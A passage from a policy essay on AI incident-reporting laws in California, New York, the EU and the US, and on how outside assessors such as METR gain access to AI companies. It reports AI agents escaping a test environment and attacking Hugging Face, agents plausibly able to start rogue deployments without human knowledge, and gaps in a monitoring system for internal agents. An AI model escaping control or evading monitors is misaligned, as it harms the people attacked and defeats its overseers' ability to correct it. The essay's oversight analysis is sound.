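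Even a compulsory report would have given the state very little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions that its four items wouldn't cover, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how quickly OpenAI noticed, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. The public learned what it knows because the victim spoke up and OpenAI chose to explain what happened and let some outsiders investigate.

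Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change outsiders' understanding of the risk. That would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological skills, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. A developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details later.

From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the figures combined and the names removed. Readers may well guess which developer was involved if the first summary contains only one incident. If it contains none, they won't know whether nothing serious happened, the definition of an incident was too narrow or developers failed to report.

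SB 53 was meant to generate evidence for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). Its incident reports haven't yet produced any public evidence, but their failure to cover the attack has changed the debate. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state's advisers recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Most of this would need new legislation.

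### New York's shorter deadline

New York's amended RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. New York's 72-hour deadline will therefore produce faster reports of the same narrow set of events, most of which the press would cover anyway.

New York's RAISE Act has produced no reports because it isn't yet in force. DIGIT, the office that will receive them, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Its online portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit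 to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Registration may be more useful than it sounds because it will give at least one American government a list of the large companies that admit to training frontier models. California's law doesn't provide such a list.

### What the EU can ask for

The EU's rules require much more. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation. The Code of Practice includes a standard form covering a model's design, training data, compute and energy use. Most of this information stays with the developer until the AI Office requests it, so fewer people hold a copy. Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a safety report on each of their largest models.

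The Code sets different deadlines for different harms:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cyber security breach, including a cyberattack involving the model
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Developers then send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The attack on Hugging Face fits the five-day category much better than it fits anything in SB 53.

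The AI Act lets officials request only information that is strictly necessary for their work, and requires them to protect trade secrets and source code. They can still use the documents they receive to enforce the Act, so developers don't get the protection that a statistical agency would offer.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of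 both companies as soon as that month.

The investigations may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing on a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the escapes, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If the lawyers are right, the EU's detailed reporting rules won't apply to some of the most worrying incidents so far. The Commission hasn't published any of the companies' answers.

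### The American compute survey that never started

The United States came close to collecting regular figures on training compute. President Biden's October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, the same law that gave weight to its request to chip makers in 2021. The department ran a pilot survey of AI developers in early 2024, and that September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version:

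1. Every quarter, a company would tell the Bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. The Bureau would send it questions about the training, the security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer.

The proposal defined a very large cluster partly as one capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example. Running at 40% of full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. With a survey covering the next six months, the government would therefore often have learned about a frontier model before its training began.

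Confidentiality was reasonably strong. The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing confidential answers, and those who deliberately do so can go to prison. But the government could have used the answers for more than statistics.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finalized the proposal. It also hasn't published results from the pilot, so the public can't tell whether companies answered fully or whether officials learned anything.

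Nothing in American law has replaced the survey. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover but don't require developers to report how much they use, so outsiders can't be sure who is covered. In January 2026, the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations were xAI and OpenAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although other companies had models of similar ability.

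EU regulators can learn more than American officials about the compute used for a model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 operations, and the AI Office can ask for the exact compute. American officials mostly have the same sources as the public, such as Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's prospectus.

### Federal promises and demands in 2026

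No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Public companies must disclose a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but an alarming test result might never meet that condition. One bill in Congress would require developers to report their models' attempts to evade human oversight.

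The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so it is not yet known what the auditors will find or how much of it anyone else will see.

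The government also has a secret, voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials finished it by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. They mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

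The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the federal AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some details of how the government tests for dangerous abilities should probably stay secret, but if the whole framework is secret, the public can't tell what companies have agreed to hand over or whether they have done so.

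The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used subpoenas. It confirmed in October that it had sent them to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

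These demands can reach emails and internal reports that no AI reporting law covers. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so its questions will probably focus on whether companies misled customers. Companies under investigation also have good reason to hand over only what the subpoena requires. The FTC hasn't published anything it has received.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

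None of the state laws specifically requires developers to report how much of their research their own models now do. This matters because a developer whose models did most of the work could advance much faster than outsiders expect, with less human supervision. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). California's advisers called for similar transparency the next month.

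A detailed account of which research tasks AI can take over would be one of the hardest disclosures to make safely, because it would help a rival decide what to automate next. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report was on this subject. The government could collect the detailed account confidentially and publish something much coarser, such as whether any developer's models had run a research project from start to finish without human help.

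### Whether federal law has replaced state duties

The federal government has not so far overridden state AI reporting laws. A December 2025 executive order provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard (Best Law Firms' *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York's Rewrite*). But the order doesn't itself override any state law (JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*). That would take further action by an agency or a court. xAI's constitutional challenge to California concerns a law on training data, not safety reporting.

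Congress could directly override many state AI laws by passing the proposed Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the bill the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

California, New York and Illinois also let developers meet some state obligations by following federal standards that are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal standard, which can be a law, a regulation or just a guidance document.

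This could save developers from reporting the same incident twice. But under SB 53, the federal standard need not require any report to the state. If California designated a federal system that kept its reports secret from the states, its officials might stop hearing about incidents altogether. They could avoid this by designating only standards that guarantee them a copy of each report.

### Passing reports to other governments

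A report often needs to reach someone other than the office that received it. A state emergency agency can do little about a model that helps people build weapons, but a federal agency or another country's AI institute might know what to test. Arnold and Llerena argue that most of the work is done once a company has written a report, so governments should share it with whoever can use it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

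SB 53 lets officials pass on some reports, but the list doesn't include the summaries of internal-use risk, which are the reports most likely to contain early signs of danger from unreleased models.

The risk of a leak grows with every recipient. If each office that holds a report has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten offices leaks it that year is about 18%.

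A report's legal protection can also change when one agency shares it with another. California's exemption applies only to the state's own public-records law. A federal agency that received the report would be subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act and might never have promised the developer secrecy. The new recipient may also have enforcement powers that the first agency lacked, which is what companies feared when the FTC sought their census forms.

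Developers may also worry about sharing between countries, because a foreign government may be supporting one of their competitors. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute would be an obvious partner. But Britain's freedom-of-information exemption for commercial interests doesn't apply if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in withholding the information, so a developer might have to rely on one of the law's other exemptions.

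No government has published an account of AI incident reports passing through these channels, so there is no direct evidence of how often the reports would leak or how much good sharing them would do. Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing that a recipient needs the first office's permission to forward a report or use it against the developer. They could also leave out details such as training methods and compute, as Kolt and colleagues propose for incident reports.

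## Outside assessors inside AI companies

Some developers have voluntarily shown outside assessors records that no AI reporting law has made public. Most of what is known about how such access works comes from METR, which has seen non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each time, METR and the company had to agree on what METR could see, who controlled the wording of the report, what the company could remove from it, and whether the company could withdraw.

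### A pilot with four companies

METR's pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. Each also told METR how it used and monitored AI internally and how quickly the AI was improving.

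METR then turned these secrets into a public report:

1. It wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and could have others removed or made anonymous.
3. METR wrote a public report about the four companies together, which they had no right to approve.
4. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

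The companies could therefore withhold facts without controlling METR's conclusions. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. It published this finding about the group even though no company would choose to advertise it.

Other terms favoured the companies more. Any of them could have left without explanation until it approved the facts about itself. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left after reading an embarrassing private report, the public report would still have described a pilot with four companies. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start. That would reveal no trade secrets, but some companies might then refuse to join.

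In its redaction statement for the pilot, METR mentioned only the redactions it considered important to its conclusions. It says companies also removed details that were interesting but that it didn't think worth flagging. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers can learn that agents inside these companies might escape control on a small scale, but not which company monitored them least effectively.

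METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and how hard it argued over redactions.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

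Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included measurements from different stages of training, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. But METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

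Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Across that range, progress that used to take a year would take roughly four to nine months.

The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny gives METR's results:

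| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the public benchmark scores therefore can't tell whether Anthropic has barely sped up or nearly tripled its pace. METR's estimate of "about twice" also rests on evidence that readers can't see.

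METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on it. In informal polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls very little weight. The gap between a 12-fold speedup in staff's work and a twofold speedup in model improvement is a good reason to let an outsider look at more than what staff believe.

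### What METR could and could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers about the removals and to list what was missing, and its report includes a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

The table below sets the kinds of evidence that Anthropic withheld, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, beside what METR published on the same subjects.

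| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | Growth in benchmark scores, including scores for some unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | METR's estimate of AI's share, and its confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same compute) |
| What happens next | AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though staff saw early signs | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts |

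The scores for unreleased models were a valuable disclosure. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With them included, the data also no longer fit the view that Anthropic's models made one sudden jump and then kept improving at the usual rate, which Mowshowitz argues the public models alone could support.

METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. A redaction statement therefore can't always explain what is missing, but it can still help readers judge how far to trust a report. METR said that almost nothing important was missing from the pilot report, but that most of the best evidence was missing from this one. Readers would have good reason to ignore redaction statements if they were all as reassuring as the pilot's.

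### How the terms have changed

Anthropic began hosting a METR team in October. Its six members use the company's equipment and offices and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

| | Pilot with four companies | Research assessment at Anthropic | Embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
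| Access | Internal models and non-public information | Internal records and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Internal tools and workspace |
| Control of the text | METR wrote the public report without needing approval | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | METR can publish, and Anthropic says it has no veto over findings |
| Redaction | Each company could remove non-public facts about itself | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Anthropic can remove information in categories set in advance, and decides what falls within them |
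| Exit | Silent, until the company approved its facts | Anthropic could decline requests, and dropped one check | Voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it |

Some assessments give the company much more control over the wording. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, using ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's document about the model. Readers of that document can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

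Letting a company remove only information in categories agreed in advance should be better than letting it remove anything non-public. If the categories were compute, training methods and security details, for example, Anthropic couldn't remove a passage merely because it was embarrassing. But a company that interprets the categories itself can stretch them. An embarrassing passage about a failed safety test will often mention a training method, which the company could use as a reason to remove the whole passage.

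### Assessors at OpenAI

METR also spent three weeks with Redwood Research testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An assessor that leaves after three weeks can't easily check later repairs, which is one of the better arguments for embedding a team permanently.

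METR published much more of its reasoning when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its report explained the investigators' methods, though not their prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can.

That openness may have been easier to arrange for an incident than for a study of research methods. The attack was already public, and OpenAI had an interest in explaining it. A rival would also learn little from an account of how agents escaped a test about how to build better models, which was the subject of the evidence Anthropic withheld. If this explanation is right, an outside assessor will usually be able to publish more about what went wrong at a company than about how quickly it is advancing.

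### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, has a public version and a longer private version that METR read. One sentence in the public version is accurate but can leave readers with the wrong impression.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

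A figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. If 1.97 is the best guess and the typical error in such an estimate is 0.3, which is generous, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high. If that justifies lowering the best guess to 1.9, the chance is still about 37%. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" might have assumed the figure was 1.3 or 1.5 and thought the question was settled.

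METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It would also have given rivals very little, since they already knew that Anthropic's research was significantly faster, and the rounded figure doesn't show how Anthropic achieved this. Anthropic later let METR publish the figure of 1.97, although it had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. The figure may have become less sensitive by November, but three months is a short time for a real secret to lose its value.

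The number mattered because companies attach commitments to such thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can contribute to this argument only by using published evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares METR's public report with Anthropic's safety policy. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded that it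 already had. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, so any careful reader could make this kind of check. The withheld estimates of algorithmic progress might well confirm or overturn the conclusion.

### A missing answer counted as a no

METR (2026) had found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative response in a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. It used the survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from that model or a weaker one automating research.

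One answer matters more when fewer people reply. Suppose a company asks ten researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Nine say no and one leaves the question blank, but the company reports that all ten said no. If the tenth researcher left it blank because the honest answer was "probably", the correct result would have been that one in ten thought the model probably could.

However, even ten real answers of "no" would be weak evidence. If about 26% of a large staff thought the model was capable enough, a random sample of ten would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. METR considered the small sample one of the survey's more serious problems, along with Anthropic's framing of the questions and the lack of detail in the possible answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before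 it could do all of the work.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but not with its argument. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests of the model. METR published its original review alongside a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that people read the original. This lets readers see what was wrong with the report before Anthropic corrected it.

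No trade secret needed protecting here. The error could be detected only from the completed survey forms, and an outsider who saw them could have found it in minutes. METR also had to rely on evidence that readers can't see. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR explains that it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its view, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

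### The case for withholding the evidence

Anthropic's argument for redaction is strongest for the most detailed evidence. If its records showed that AI had tripled the speed of one stage of training and barely affected another, a rival could immediately move its engineers to the first stage. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, argued after METR's report came out that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

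A report meant to warn people about how fast AI is improving could speed it up further, so people worried about that pace have a reason to take the risk of disclosure seriously. Anthropic says it gives evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything, and that it wants them to understand its systems as well as it does. On this view, an evaluator who has seen everything gives the public a trustworthy verdict without giving rivals anything they can use.

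Cotra argues that an assessor should work more like a scientist, looking for new evidence about whether AI systems might escape human control and publishing as much of it as possible, instead of giving a verdict on a company's claims. In Cotra's view, the science of this risk is too young for an assessor to check those claims the way an accountant checks a balance. Most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for testing them.

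Cotra also thinks that outside scientists would judge the evidence differently from the companies' staff, because the scientists would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have much less to gain from faster progress. If only employees and a few assessors can see the evidence, people who benefit from speed will have a large say in how much safety is enough. Cotra accepts that assessors will have to redact some intellectual property and won't have time to document everything, but wants readers to have to trust only that an assessor isn't lying, not that it has made every difficult judgment correctly.

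METR's assessment of Anthropic falls well short of this. It is hard to judge whether AI or something else caused the acceleration, so outside scientists would want to do so for themselves, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence. The company is probably right that some of this evidence would help rivals. But it removed whole kinds of evidence, and a rougher version of some of it might have been safe to disclose. For example, Anthropic could have given its estimate of algorithmic progress as a range, such as "between two and four times the rate of 2024". Scientists could then have judged whether the benchmark results were plausible, without rivals learning which algorithms had improved.

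### Negotiating over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, in private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned that findings could reveal trade secrets. The article appeared two days before Anthropic announced its embedded team.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information. Negotiations over editorial restrictions continued into October.

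Anthropic's position suggests that new evaluators get worse terms than METR, which can publish findings that Anthropic cannot veto. This is understandable, because a company has no reason yet to trust a new evaluator with its secrets. But the evaluator may then have to earn its independence by first producing reports the company will approve. Companies would have less power to make evaluators seek their approval if they all offered every qualified evaluator the same minimum terms.

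Evaluators may censor themselves to protect their access, even when a company has no veto over what they publish. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, writing that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. A smaller organisation with only one client might have kept quiet.

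### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, for the same reasons McCandlish had given. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

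The committee isn't a competitor, so Anthropic's argument must be that the information would leak or that the committee would publish it. That fear is reasonable when applied to politicians whose job is to question companies in public, but it is a less convincing reason to withhold the evidence from everyone in the British government. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute, which already handles confidential information from developers. The institute could read the unredacted report and tell the committee whether the redactions were necessary and whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.

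Anthropic's cooperation with British testers has limits too. In September it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). It had no obligation to submit the model.

American legislators are in a stronger position because they can subpoena a company based in their own country. Mowshowitz thought the redactions were worth accepting to get the report at all, but he endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress use this power. A subpoena could obtain the evidence that METR saw. It could also make the next company less willing to let an assessor write anything down, much as *St. Regis* gave companies a reason to destroy their copies of census forms.

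### Companies choose who assesses them

In the arrangements so far, the company also decides which assessors to let in, and better redaction rules wouldn't fix that weakness. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff and authority.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking would normally have to step aside. METR's assessment of Anthropic also involved a more conventional conflict of interest, because one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

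Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long supported work on AI risk. Gyges fears that METR will be too kind to Anthropic, while someone suspicious of effective altruism might expect METR to exaggerate the dangers. Publishing the evidence would help with both complaints, because readers could then check whether it supports the conclusions.

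METR seems willing to criticize the companies it assesses. It told readers that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, that the August wording was less informative than it could have been, and that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. But METR also admits that it left unflattering claims out of the pilot report, so its published criticisms are only those it decided were worth making.

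The complaint that outside assessors lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove them. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. An embedded evaluator might be more like a guest who has permission to write about what they see inside the company.

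### Four volunteers and mostly one assessor

These cases are limited evidence of how outside assessment would work across the industry. The four companies in the pilot volunteered and could have left. Companies that expect a bad report have the most reason not to take part, so the pilot provides very little information about xAI or the Chinese developers. METR did most of the work described here, so it is also unclear how much of the success came from the arrangements and how much from METR's reputation.

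No serious dispute has yet tested the terms. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about its research, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks described in both of Anthropic's Risk Reports were low. Nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using and the evidence fell within a category that Anthropic could redact.

Outsiders also cannot measure whether the redactions were worth it, because they don't know how much the missing evidence would have helped rivals or changed outsiders' opinions. METR and Anthropic are among the few who could make an informed guess, but one wanted to publish more than the other. An independent referee who read both versions could at least judge whether each redaction matched the reason given for it.

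### Whether the assessor can keep a secret

An assessor that works with several companies is a better target for intruders than an employee of any one of them. If METR kept its four private reports from the pilot in one place, an intruder could steal secrets from four leading developers at once.

METR's files have already attracted attention. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents:

- In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit.
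- In May attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. They tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident, but failed.

METR and its security consultants believe that the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. METR still treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Its openness about them gives companies some reassurance that it would admit to a breach. But the exposed connection shows that a company has good reason to worry about sharing secrets even with an assessor whose intentions it trusts.

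Some of METR's practices limit the damage that a leak could do. Each company in the pilot got its own private report, which makes it easier to keep one company's secrets from another. METR also keeps some material from some of its own staff. Cotra, for example, had to rely on the public version of the Anthropic report. An embedded team that works on the company's own equipment may not need to take the most sensitive records away. This protects the company, but it leaves the assessor without its own copy if the company later disputes what the records contained.

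### Making assessment a profession

Most of these problems also arise in other kinds of inspection, and several people have proposed borrowing the solutions used there. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. Gyges quotes him as saying that they would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

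Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess and should have expertise in how tests of AI can go wrong. Those are sensible minimum standards, but Gyges's comparison with accountants suggests adding rules on personal relationships. A waiting period before evaluators could take a job at a company they had assessed would also help. But because the field is small, strict rules might exclude many of the people best able to do the work, at least for the first few years.

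Assessors also need common methods. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Even honest assessors could reach different conclusions about the same model if they run it with different software, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

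*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them on many companies' models. The tests would stay private, but the results would be shared. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on how to run public tests and sign a joint report of the results. The proposal follows the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because a good rating helps them sell cars.

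Safety ratings would probably be a weaker incentive for AI companies than for carmakers, since much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never bought it. Crash testers can also buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's consent. Unreleased models aren't for sale, so assessors need either the company's consent or a law that requires the company to give them access.

The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord will soon provide more cases, but each company could still choose one that asks easy questions. Developers could instead pay into a common fund that a government or an independent body would use to assign each of them an auditor. The auditor would then have much less to lose by objecting to a redaction. The same body could settle disputes over what counts as a trade secret, so that companies would no longer interpret the rules about their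 own secrets.
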